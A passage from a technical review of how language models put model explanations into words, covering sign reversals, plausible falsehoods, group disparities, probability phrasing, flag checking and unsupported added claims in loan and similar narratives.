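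Language models reproduce people's broad opinions about explanations fairly well. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a user study with seven language models in place of the participants, and the models reproduced most of its conclusions. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language model judges correctly rated having an explanation above having none, but concluded that they can't yet fully replace people. Both studies concern general qualities such as usefulness. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites the first study as evidence that language models are less reliable at checking numbers, which is most of what checking signal faithfulness requires.

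People are not perfect judges either. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers about loan and diabetes predictions from 1 to 5. Each question had one answer from a template and one from an OpenAI model. Participants could see the underlying explanation and were told to treat anything beyond the supplied information as incorrect.

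| Factual correctness | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople, all answers | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Experts, answers about SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Laypeople, answers about SHAP values | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts justifiably rated the language model's answers about SHAP values very low. The system had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars meant a good outcome, but the language model sometimes used the usual convention despite its instructions. The laypeople's ratings differed less, and neither difference was statistically significant. A technical fault also prevented some participants from seeing the SHAP charts.

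Within each group, people hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though the calculation used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. Agreement on usefulness was higher, at 0.56 among experts and 0.42 among laypeople.

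Feustel and colleagues suggest calibrating judges against high-quality human annotations, but ratings like these would be a poor basis for calibration because a judge could hardly match raters who disagree with one another. Feustel and colleagues also propose asking raters for a yes or a no instead of a grade. Narrower questions should help too, since "Does this sentence say that the payment record raised the risk?" leaves less room for opinion than "Is this explanation accurate?" Mermigkis and colleagues came closer to this by labelling their texts according to a fixed protocol and discussing every disagreement until they agreed.

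## When the narrator's expectations override the signal

A narrator is more likely to get a direction wrong when the signal contradicts what the language model learned in training. Suppose the loan model had given the applicant's clean payment record an attribution of +0.06 instead of −0.06. This could happen if many people in the loan model's training data had no missed payments because they had never borrowed before, and then defaulted on their first loan. The estimate would rise to 0.57, and a faithful narrative would say that the clean record counted against the applicant. A narrator may instead write that the record helped, because lending texts usually describe a clean record as an advantage.

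Readers are unlikely to notice the error, because the false sentence sounds more reasonable than the true one. The error also hides the signals that most deserve attention. A positive attribution for a clean record may point to a fault in the data or the model, but a loan officer who reads that the record helped has no reason to look for one. General knowledge about lending can't justify the change, because "The clean record raised the estimate" describes one model's calculation and can be true even if the model is wrong about borrowers.

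### Changing the signal

A good score on ordinary cases can conceal this failure. Suppose 95% of the attributions in a lender's tables have the expected sign and a narrator reports 99% of those correctly. The other 5% are surprising, and it reports only 70% of them correctly. Its sign accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 0.976

This looks excellent, although the narrator reverses nearly a third of the surprising signals.

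A more direct test is to change the signal and see whether the text changes too. A tester can give the narrator the same loan table twice, changing only the payment record's attribution from −0.06 to +0.06. If both narratives say that the record lowered the risk, that statement doesn't depend on the attribution. The first narrative was right only because the signal happened to match the narrator's expectation. Even a perfectly accurate check of the first narrative alone couldn't reveal this.

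The stated probability should change along with the attribution, here from 0.45 to 0.57. Otherwise the table no longer fits the outcome, and the narrator may alter a sign to make it fit. Including features for which either direction is believable, such as the applicant's region, helps show how often the narrator makes mistakes when nothing is surprising. The results measure how much the text depends on the signal, but they don't predict the error rate in normal use, because real tables contain fewer surprises.

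### Reversed attributions

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran a drastic version of this test in 2024. They took 60 tables about football awards, German loans and pupils' results, each listing the four most important features. They reversed the order of the features and gave each one the opposite sign, but left the sizes of the attributions in their original places. The features kept their values, averages and descriptions. Applied to the declined loan, the procedure gives this:

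| Place | Original table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan term, +0.18 | Time in current job, −0.18 |
| 2 | Account balance, +0.10 | Payment record, +0.10 |
| 3 | Payment record, −0.06 | Account balance, −0.06 |
| 4 | Time in current job, +0.03 | Loan term, −0.03 |

Four narrators wrote from the reversed tables, and the researchers scored the texts against the original tables. A narrator that followed its reversed table perfectly would get a sign accuracy of zero, so any sign that matched the original was a departure from the table the narrator was given. The ranges below cover four runs.

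| Narrator | Wrong signs with ordinary tables | Original signs restored with reversed tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

On the loan data alone, the narrators restored 21% to 40% of the signs, although they got at most 1.6% wrong with ordinary tables.

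A sign has only two possible values, so any mistake about a reversed sign restores the original, even if expectations played no part. But mistakes unrelated to expectations should be about as common with ordinary tables as with reversed ones, so they would account for no more than about four points. The narrators couldn't have copied the original signs, because the prompt no longer contained them. The remaining mistakes most likely came from what the language models had learned about football, loans and schools.

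The narrators followed most of the reversed signs in the tables and nearly always kept to the reversed order. Presenting a minor factor as a major one is presumably easier than explaining why scoring five goals would reduce a team's chances of an award.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled 320 narratives about pupils to see which signs the narrators restored. The error rate was highest for the number of classes a pupil had failed. This fits the explanation that narrators' expectations override the signal, because a claim that past failures improve a pupil's chances is harder to justify than most. The restored signs also pointed in the intuitive direction, but the researchers acknowledge that this is weaker evidence. If the original model already counted failures against a pupil, restoring the sign could only produce the intuitive claim.

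Expectations about individual features may not be the only cause. The researchers don't mention changing the predicted probability, so a narrator given the reversed loan table would have to explain an estimate of 45% even though three of the four factors lowered the risk. It might restore the original signs to make the explanation fit the outcome. The extractor, GPT-4o, could also have misread some surprising claims as the expected ones. Its perfect score on shuffled tables doesn't rule this out.

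Hiding the feature names could help separate these causes. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examined language models that classified financial data themselves. The directions the models reported for the features' effects on their decisions often contradicted the computed ones, and the paper suggests that the feature names had shaped the reports. A narrator given the reversed tables with placeholders such as F4 instead of names, as in Burton and colleagues' system, would have little basis for expecting either sign. If it still restored signs more often than its ordinary error rate would explain, the cause would have to be something else, such as the stated outcome.

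Even when narrators kept a reversed sign, the result wasn't easy to spot. The perplexity of the reasons in these texts, a measure of how unlikely the sentences are, fell for Llama and Mistral and showed no clear change for the other two narrators. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had expected it to rise, since "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". They think the narrators probably generated plausible-sounding reasons for the reversed claims. Searching for odd statements would therefore miss many reversed claims.

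### An inverted credit narrative

A real attribution table can lead to similar errors. The faulty narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited came from Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt told Phi-2 to act as a credit risk officer and labelled the risk "HIGH". It gave each of the four selected features a signed number, which combined SHAP and LIME, and the words "increases risk" or "decreases risk", so Phi-2 didn't have to interpret the signs.

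The prompt also listed the five features that matter most across all applicants and the three to which the model is most sensitive, but didn't give the direction of their effects. It asked Phi-2 to state the main factors, compare the case with typical patterns and make a recommendation. The two lists were the only information the prompt gave about typical cases.

According to Phi-2's output, the risk was "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status" and the venture loan increased it further. The audit compared these claims with six attributions.

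| Feature | Attribution | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
| Home ownership: rents | Positive | Raises risk, correct |
| Home ownership: owns | Positive | Not mentioned |
| Loan purpose: venture | −0.0720 | Raises risk, wrong |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raises risk, wrong |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raises risk, wrong |

The audit covers six features, but the prompt supplied directions for only four, not including age, so Phi-2 must have generated a direction for age without being given one. Pratama and Tseng write at one point that the narrative inverted three of the four factors it was given. This conflicts with their finding about age, because at most two of the inverted features, income and loan purpose, can have been among the four.

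Pratama and Tseng think that Phi-2's prior knowledge overrode the evidence. They suggest it had learned that high incomes are good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This would explain what Phi-2 wrote about the loan purpose, but not what it wrote about income. According to the attribution, income lowered the risk, as one would expect for someone who earns $92,000, but Phi-2 wrote that it raised the risk.

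A simpler explanation for all the errors is that the prompt called the risk high and Phi-2 presented every feature it named as a reason for that. Phi-2 may also have been too weak for the task, since it wrote five sentences when asked for two or three. Pratama and Tseng add that the sign for income varies across applicants, but this wouldn't make one applicant's sign harder to copy.

The case is the worked example that accompanies their code. It refutes a claim in an earlier draft of their paper that the narratives accurately reflect the attributions. But a single case can't establish a failure rate, and repeating the run wouldn't help, because the chosen settings produce the same text each time. Pratama and Tseng propose auditing several hundred cases instead.

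### Plausible falsehoods in real tables

Van den Bulck and colleagues report sign accuracies from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They call the most common error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the supplied signal. In 86% of sign errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

The averages understate the problem because every decision in the study was unfavourable, so a narrator that described every feature as a reason for refusal would still get all the unfavourable features right. The smaller models wrongly described 51% to 59% of the favourable features as reasons for refusal, which is about the error rate of random guessing. Claude made this mistake for 3% of them.

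Some real signals are surprising even without tampering. In the German loan data, three favourable values sound unfavourable: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". They account for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. In its narrative about one applicant, Claude explained that over 40% of approved borrowers also had a "critical" history. All five narrators received such comparisons, so the weaker ones had the information to avoid the mistake.

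On another dataset, a model predicted which Saudi employees would leave their jobs, and the researchers treated a high prediction as a reason to deny a promotion. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the prediction for every employee in that range. GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases and wrote that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Its explanations seem to reflect a general assumption about experience rather than the attribution.

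GPT-4o mini handled importance similarly. In the German data, it ranked the checking account first regardless of its actual rank, presumably because lenders are expected to care about it.

In other cases, the narrator was given no reason for the decision and invented one. For a third of the pupils assigned to remedial classes, all three listed features favoured passing. This could happen because the threshold was only 0.1 and features outside the top three could favour failing. Similarly, if the lender's limit were 0.10, an applicant whose features lowered the estimate from 0.20 to 0.14 would still be declined.

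The prompt asked why the decision had gone against the pupil but left out the base value and the remaining attributions. A faithful narrator could have written that none of the three main factors counted against the pupil and that the estimate was still above the limit. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead described favourable features as risks. They told pupils who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

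GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It replaced an employee's value with the most common value among employees with favourable predictions, then adapted the explanation to fit. For example, it wrote that employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers". A weak narrator may confuse the comparison values in its prompt with the person's own.

### Unequal errors

These errors affected some groups more than others because the values that trigger them are more common in those groups. The table shows this for GPT-4o mini and the Saudi employees.

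| Group | Has one to five years' experience | Sign of the top feature correct |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 37% |
| Men | 26% | 70% |
| Aged 21–30 | 69% | 34% |
| Aged 31 or over | 16% | 67% |

To test whether GPT-4o mini wrote differently about women because they were women, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narratives under three conditions. The prompt gave the person's protected attributes (such as gender, age or race), left them out, or changed one of them and kept everything else the same. The prediction models had never used these attributes, so changing one should leave the explanation as it was. This reverses the logic of the sign test, in which a change in the input should change the explanation.

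When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the top feature right for 32% of them, compared with 34% before. It was right much more often for employees who really were older and had the same label. The direction errors therefore depended on years of experience, not stated age.

Hiding age and gender can't fix such an error, because the experience has to stay in the prompt, often as the feature that the narrative must explain. With health hidden, Mistral Large still got 92% of signs right for pupils in good health and 83% for those in poor health. Pupils in poor health more often had three favourable features and an unfavourable decision (44% against 25%), the situation that led the model to invent reasons.

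The evidence is less complete for the Saudi employees. The gender and age gaps in the table come from prompts that disclosed those attributes. The study reports no significant gap when the prompts withheld gender and age, but with about 50 people in each group, this doesn't show that the gaps disappeared.

Hiding the attributes also made GPT-4o mini replace employees' values more often, in 20 of 38 cases compared with 6 of 38 when the attributes were shown. For women, the share of correctly stated values fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't explain why replacements increased.

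The errors mostly disadvantaged women and young employees, but there were exceptions. In the German loan data with age hidden, GPT-4o mini ranked 64% of features correctly for applicants aged 30 or over and 86% for younger ones. The model tended to rank the checking account first, which happened to match the correct ranking better for younger applicants.

The study found 19 significant disparities in faithfulness. Eleven involved GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, so a lender could avoid most of the problem by paying for a better narrator. But a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' data may give those applicants less accurate explanations.

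Differences in coverage and tone mostly followed the protected attribute, and they occurred even with the most faithful narrators. Claude told 38% of non-white law-school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. These disclaimers took up space, and narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when race was shown and 28.0% when it was hidden.

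GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively about boys than about girls, and relabelling girls as boys produced the same drop. Hiding the attributes removed most such differences. With the attributes hidden, one of the two most faithful narrators showed no significant disparity between groups, but every other combination showed at least one.

### Tests on newer models

The reversal experiment used models from 2024. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on a related problem, in which a supplied document contradicts what the model has learned.

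In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the document 94% to 98% of the time when everything came in a single turn. Over several turns, how often they followed it depended on how certain the model was of its own answer.

| Model | Followed the document, least certain | Followed the document, most certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% |
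| Gemini | 96% | 95% |

Instructions also had a large effect. When the prompt told Gemini to rely on its own knowledge, it followed the document only 12% of the time.

The single-turn figures are encouraging, since a narrator usually gets its table and instructions in one prompt. The multi-turn figures suggest that a narrator is most likely to err when a signal contradicts something the model has learned firmly, such as the value of a clean payment record. But answering a factual question from a document is a simpler task than explaining a decision, and the study didn't use attributions.

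*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared five models and recorded whether they pointed out the conflict. GPT and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often. Gemini and two open models pointed out the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. The models pointed out conflicts least often on the dataset that misled them most, and the paper attributes this to how plausible that dataset's false evidence was.

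Sticking to established knowledge is useful when a user wants the truth and the document is wrong, but it is a fault in a narrator, whose task is to report what the prediction model did. A good narrator would report the surprising direction and could add that it is unusual, to alert the loan officer to a possible problem with the prediction model.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested a language model that made its own predictions from clinical data, with or without feature attributions (SHAP values) from a separate prediction model. Supplying the attributions raised the language model's agreement with the prediction model on the direction of features' effects from 60.0% to 99.9%, but its accuracy rose by only three percentage points. The paper calls this "shallow adoption" because the language model repeated the attributions without changing its conclusions much.

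That is a weakness in a predictor, but a narrator has no conclusion to change and only needs to repeat the directions correctly. The model's unaided directions often differed from the attributions, as the 60.0% shows, so the near-perfect agreement is a good sign. But the attributions were genuine, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would still repeat them if their signs were reversed.

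## Putting probabilities, labels and risk flags into words

Attributions explain an estimate, but a narrative usually also has to state the estimate and what followed from it. For the declined loan, that means stating five separate facts, which careless wording can easily confuse.

| Signal | Declined loan | Faulty wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | "You are likely to default" |
| Threshold | 0.40 | "You did not reach the 40% you needed" |
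| Label | Declined | "We found that you would default" |
| Uncertainty of the estimate | Not supplied | "We are 45% sure of our assessment" |
| Flag | Income not verified, no effect | "Your unverified income raised the risk" |

An applicant with a 55% chance of repaying a loan should not be described as "likely to default". A language model may write this anyway if the label is "declined", because declined applicants usually have a high risk of default. But a lender can sensibly decline people who would probably repay, since one default may cost more than the interest earned on several good loans.

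Thresholds are also easy to garble. Claude Sonnet 4.6's narrative about the German applicant with the 48-month loan calls the 70% likelihood of credit risk "well above the 25% threshold required for approval". Van den Bulck and colleagues class this narrative as fully faithful, and both numbers are right. But "required for approval" could suggest that applicants need at least 25%, and "likelihood of credit risk" leaves unclear what has a 70% chance of happening. "We decline applications when the estimated chance of default is above 40%" avoids both problems.

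Risk bands and percentiles cause similar problems. Dou and Cao class fraud scores from 0.1 to just under 0.8 as medium risk and state that their bands are not decision thresholds. If a narrator receives only the band, its explanation can't distinguish a score of 0.12 from one of 0.79. OCBC's prompt, described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, gives both the probability that a customer is a money mule and the percentile of that score. A score at the 99th percentile is higher than 99% of the others, but it doesn't mean the customer has a 99% chance of being a mule.

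The estimate of 0.45 can itself be uncertain. Some prediction models produce many probabilities for one applicant instead of one. If 95% of them lie between 0.42 and 0.48, the estimate is clearly above the lender's limit. If they lie between 0.32 and 0.59, nearly a quarter may be below the limit, although the central estimate is still 0.45. Guidance from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2018), separates likelihood, which is expressed as a probability, from confidence, which is based on the evidence and how far it agrees. The loan narrator receives no measure of uncertainty, so it should not comment on how sure the lender is.

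Presenting the income flag as a cause of the score could have legal consequences. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), American refusal notices based on credit scores must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", and may not leave out a principal reason. The lender's model never scored the flag, so it doesn't belong among the reasons. In other systems a flag does decide the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers denials by rule, such as refusals of food assistance, where any one of several sets of facts can be enough for a denial. A narrator can't infer a flag's role from its name, so the signal has to include that role.

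### Nine language models choosing words

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested whether language models choose suitable words for a probability and its uncertainty. They simulated the predictions with Beta distributions, which are curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The peak of each curve, called the mode (m), served as the likelihood. Each curve also has a "prior sample size" (k), which acts like the number of past observations behind the estimate, so a higher k gives a narrower curve. They combined ten modes from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten sizes from 50 to 950 to make 100 distributions.

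The researchers drew 100 probabilities from each distribution and listed them in a prompt. The language model had to pick one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The prompts used six settings: floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurant recommendations and trips to see the northern lights. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random), for a total of 60,000 queries per model.

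Consistency is the share of repetition pairs in which the model chose the same phrase. Calibration, in this study, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
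| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, always used the same likelihood phrase for each mode. Several small models were consistent but not well calibrated. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for example, repeated its likelihood phrase 96% of the time but scored only 0.18 for calibration. The setting affected most models' scores, but no setting helped or hurt every model. Raising the temperature made most models less consistent and slightly better calibrated, but had no effect on GPT-5.4.

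The researchers then stated m and k in the prompt, so the models no longer had to work them out from 100 numbers. Neither consistency nor calibration improved for any model, and several of the smaller ones did slightly worse, although their calibration varied less from one setting to another. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the words, not in the statistics. This is convincing for likelihood, because a mode of 0.85 needs no further interpretation, but less convincing for uncertainty. Nobody can tell from a prior sample size of 450 whether to write "somewhat certain" or "highly certain" unless they know what counts as a large one.

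### Order and fit

The calibration score compares every pair of predictions that received different phrases:

score = (pairs in the right order / all such pairs) × log(g) / log(7)

A pair is in the right order if the model gave the stronger phrase to the higher number, and a tie counts as half. Here g is the number of different phrases the model used, so the second factor penalises a narrow vocabulary.

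The score therefore doesn't test whether a phrase fits its number. Suppose a model used "exceptionally unlikely" for every mode up to 0.35, "very unlikely" for 0.45, "unlikely" for 0.55 and the next phrase up the scale for each higher mode. It would get a perfect 1, although it called a 55% chance unlikely. A program that followed the IPCC's definitions exactly would do worse. The IPCC defines "virtually certain" as at least 99% and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%, so the program would never use either phrase for modes between 0.05 and 0.95. GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases, but this program would have only five left, so it could score no more than log(5) / log(7), or 0.83.

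The researchers also measured how far each prediction was from the midpoint of the range that experts assign to the chosen phrase. The average distance was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.24 and 0.41 for seven other models. Even the program that followed the IPCC exactly would be off by about 0.06 on these modes, because the IPCC's ranges are wide. GPT-5.4's phrases therefore fit the numbers well and were also in the right order.

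The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. All nine models kept to a few moderate phrases, and a model that uses two phrases in perfect order scores only 0.36, about the same as GPT-5.4. But the models had little reason to use stronger phrases on this grid. Even at the lowest k, about 95% of the probabilities lie within 14 percentage points of the average, so "completely uncertain" would have been wrong throughout. The width of the curve also depends on the mode, and with k at 50 it is about half as wide at a mode of 0.05 as at 0.45. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance instead of k, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

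The instructions may also have confused the models. The sample prompt defines uncertainty as "uncertainty in the predicted risk", but the ten variants of the instructions ask how uncertain the event is. These are different, since the outcome of a coin toss is very uncertain even though its probability is known precisely. A lender that wants a narrator to describe the uncertainty of an estimate should avoid this ambiguity in its own prompt.

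### Printing the number or fixing the words

A lender can avoid the problem by not letting the narrator choose the words. The simplest way is to insert the number through a placeholder: "We estimated a 45% chance of default. We decline applications above 40%." This keeps the five-point gap that decided the case. Near the limit, rounding can exaggerate or hide a small gap. An applicant approved at 0.404 under a limit of 0.405 would see 40% against 41%, while one approved at 0.396 under a limit of 0.40 would see 40% against 40%. Many readers also misunderstand numbers, and 45% can look more exact than it is. Whether 45% of such applicants really default is a separate question.

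The other way is to have ordinary code look up a phrase in a fixed table and give it to the narrator to copy. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses such a table to express language models' confidence in their own answers, and bases it on a meta-analysis of how people interpret these phrases. A lender could adapt the IPCC's scale, whose ranges overlap ("likely" covers 66% to 100%), by giving each probability only the strongest phrase that applies.

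| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Over 1%, up to 10% | Very unlikely |
| Over 10%, up to 33% | Unlikely |
| Over 33%, under 66% | About as likely as not |
| 66% to under 90% | Likely |
| 90% to under 99% | Very likely |
| 99% or more | Virtually certain |

The same number now always produces the same phrase, and an auditor can check the phrase with one lookup. But the phrase no longer explains the decision, because an approved applicant at 38% and a declined one at 45% are both described as "about as likely as not" to default. Applicants at 65% and 67% get different phrases although their risks are almost the same, while 2% and 8% are both "very unlikely" although one risk is four times the other. A lender whose applicants mostly have low probabilities of default would need finer divisions at the low end of the scale.

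Using a table also doesn't ensure that people read the phrase as intended. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites older studies in which people took "likely" to mean about 70% to 72%, near the bottom of the IPCC's range. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when its consequences are severe. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different number in a loan letter than in a letter about a dangerous drug reaction.

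A strong narrator that chooses its own words loses about as much precision. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn a number from 0 to 100 into a word, then separately asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Llama 3 8B by 28, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. Even GPT-5.5's error is nearly as large as the gap between the declined applicant and the limit. Most of the models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do, so a reader may infer a lower risk than the model meant. "Possible" meant about 51% to the models and 37% to people, which is a good reason to leave it out of any table.

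Printing the number and the phrase together, as in "45%, about as likely as not", helps readers who struggle with percentages and lets others compare the number with the limit.

### Alerts raised by rules

A narrative about rule-based flags should mention every flag, invent none and leave their severity unchanged. Checking this requires a list of flags that exists before the language model writes the narrative. OCBC's "red flags" can't be checked this way because the model writes them from the attributions. Their number depends on the model as well as the customer. For the same 20 alerts, GPT-OSS wrote an average of 2.80 red flags per case, Qwen3 3.35 and Gemma 3.55.

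Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, use a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to explain security alerts on educational networks. Fixed rules give each alert a severity and a response plan, and then the model writes advice for the administrator. The software treats the severity as read-only. A validator checks that the output has the required fields, uses permitted values and agrees with the evidence. It replaces anything unsupported with text from the rules or from a stored description of that type of alert. *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols* (2026) similarly freezes a patient's risk score before a validator repairs the report.

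Huynh and colleagues compared versions with and without the language model on ten simulated alerts, three times each. Using the rules and stored descriptions alone, all 30 runs met every automatic criterion. With the language model, 18 of the 30 runs did, the validator had to intervene every time, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer. A larger model would probably do better, but a language model may add little where a good description of an alert already exists. The criteria test whether the output follows the format and rules, not what the text means, so the severity field could be correct while the sentences beside it understate how serious the alert is.

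In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked the text of summaries that language models wrote from home-sensor records of people with dementia. For each of 100 patient-days, rules listed the abnormal events, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140, and separately listed any that lasted at least 30 minutes. A summary got credit for an event only if it named the measurement and called it abnormal. Events in a summary that matched nothing on the list counted as invented, but the published results don't give a rate for these.

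Four open models that received the raw readings mentioned between 0% and 2% of the abnormal events. When the researchers supplied summary statistics and markers for abnormal values, the same models mentioned 19% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from charts, mentioned 46%, but it is a much stronger model and its prompt told it to use the wording that the matching program looked for, so the comparison is weak evidence that charts are better than text. Llama 3 8B mentioned no abnormal events when working from raw readings, yet a language-model judge gave those summaries 4 out of 5 for clarity, the joint highest score.

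The matching rule doesn't check whether a summary gets the severity right. One summary gave a peak blood pressure of 150 when the reading had reached 188, and put the peak at the wrong time of day. The summary would still get credit for the event because it called the pressure abnormally high.

A lender could test all three requirements by numbering its flags and having an extractor list each flag the narrative mentions, along with its stated severity. Code can then find any missing, extra or altered flags. The extractor should also return the role the narrative gives each flag, to catch cases where it wrongly presents the unverified income as the reason for the refusal.

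A narrative should fail if it omits even one serious flag. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), complete clinical notes had an average coverage of 0.953, and notes with an omission had 0.929, so no cut-off on the average could separate them well. A rule that combined each fact's verdict with a grade for the seriousness of omitting it caught 2.7 times as many faulty notes from the same verdicts.

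These checks have to run on the final text. In *Fin_Agent at FinEval 2026* (2026), a step that shortened answers to fit a word limit deleted a required label from six of them. Text from templates needs checking too. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detection system whose template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" when the explanation concerned an overall indicator and identified no payments. The developers fixed this by giving that kind of alert its own wording.

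## Reasons and advice that the signal does not contain

A narrative about the declined loan might read like this:

> The 48-month term raised the estimated risk the most, because a lot can change in a borrower's life over four years. Few of our successful applicants choose such a long term. If you apply again for a shorter loan, you should get it.

Only the first clause restates the loan table. The rest consists of added claims, which are statements that the signals neither support nor contradict. A program can catch a reversed direction because it conflicts with an entry in the table, but added claims conflict with no entry, and most of the checks described so far miss them. Yet applicants may care most about these claims, since they want to know why the term matters and what to do next.

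### Kinds of added claims

Each kind of added claim needs different data before anyone can check it.

| Kind | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reason | "Long loans are risky because circumstances change" | A causal study of borrowers |
| Comparison | "Few successful applicants choose such a long term" | The terms of all approved loans |
| General knowledge | "Lenders see a low balance as a warning sign" | A source that the lender has approved |
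| Reassurance | "You can rely on this assessment" | The model's error rates and a test for unusual inputs |
| Advice | "Apply for a shorter loan" | The model's output for the changed application |

Whether a claim counts as added depends on the prompt. If the prompt gives the narrator the average term of approved loans, the signals support "longer than average" but may not support "few".

Causal reasons are easy to mistake for part of the signal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal statements from published papers, such as that a feature "caused" a prediction. No standard attribution method supports these statements without strong assumptions about how the data arose. A causal reading needs a separate causal model, which specifies what affects what. For example, people on tight budgets may choose long loans to keep their instalments low. Loan length would then predict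 default without causing it, and a shorter loan with higher instalments could make the same borrower more likely to default.

Reassurance can mislead readers even when every sentence is faithful to the signals. In the experiment with corrupted energy data, the narrators described the strange inputs as if they were normal, and readers recognised fewer of the unreliable forecasts. *Quality Without Usefulness* suggests showing readers a separate warning, based on a comparison with the training data, before the narrative.

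### Scoring reasons by how improbable they are

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score added reasons automatically, using perplexity. A language model gives each token of a sentence (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For N tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Replacing the last token with a token eight times less likely doubles the perplexity to 20. The hope is that false reasons contain more of these unlikely tokens.

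The first test was encouraging. The researchers took 50 reasons at random from narratives, dropped three that only stated facts about the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them less reasonable. The rewriting lowered perplexity for only five, and only slightly. The largest fall was for a reason about students' social lives, which could plausibly help or harm their grades.

Perplexity did not reliably measure the plausibility of reasons from the narratives with reversed attributions, since it did not consistently rise for them. It differed between writers about as much as it changed when the attributions were reversed. With one scoring model, average perplexity was 74 to 85 for reasons by Mistral Large and 95 to 103 for reasons by GPT-4o, while reversing the attributions changed the averages by −18 to +14. Reasons written by people scored 85 to 92, so by this measure they were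 less plausible than Mistral's.

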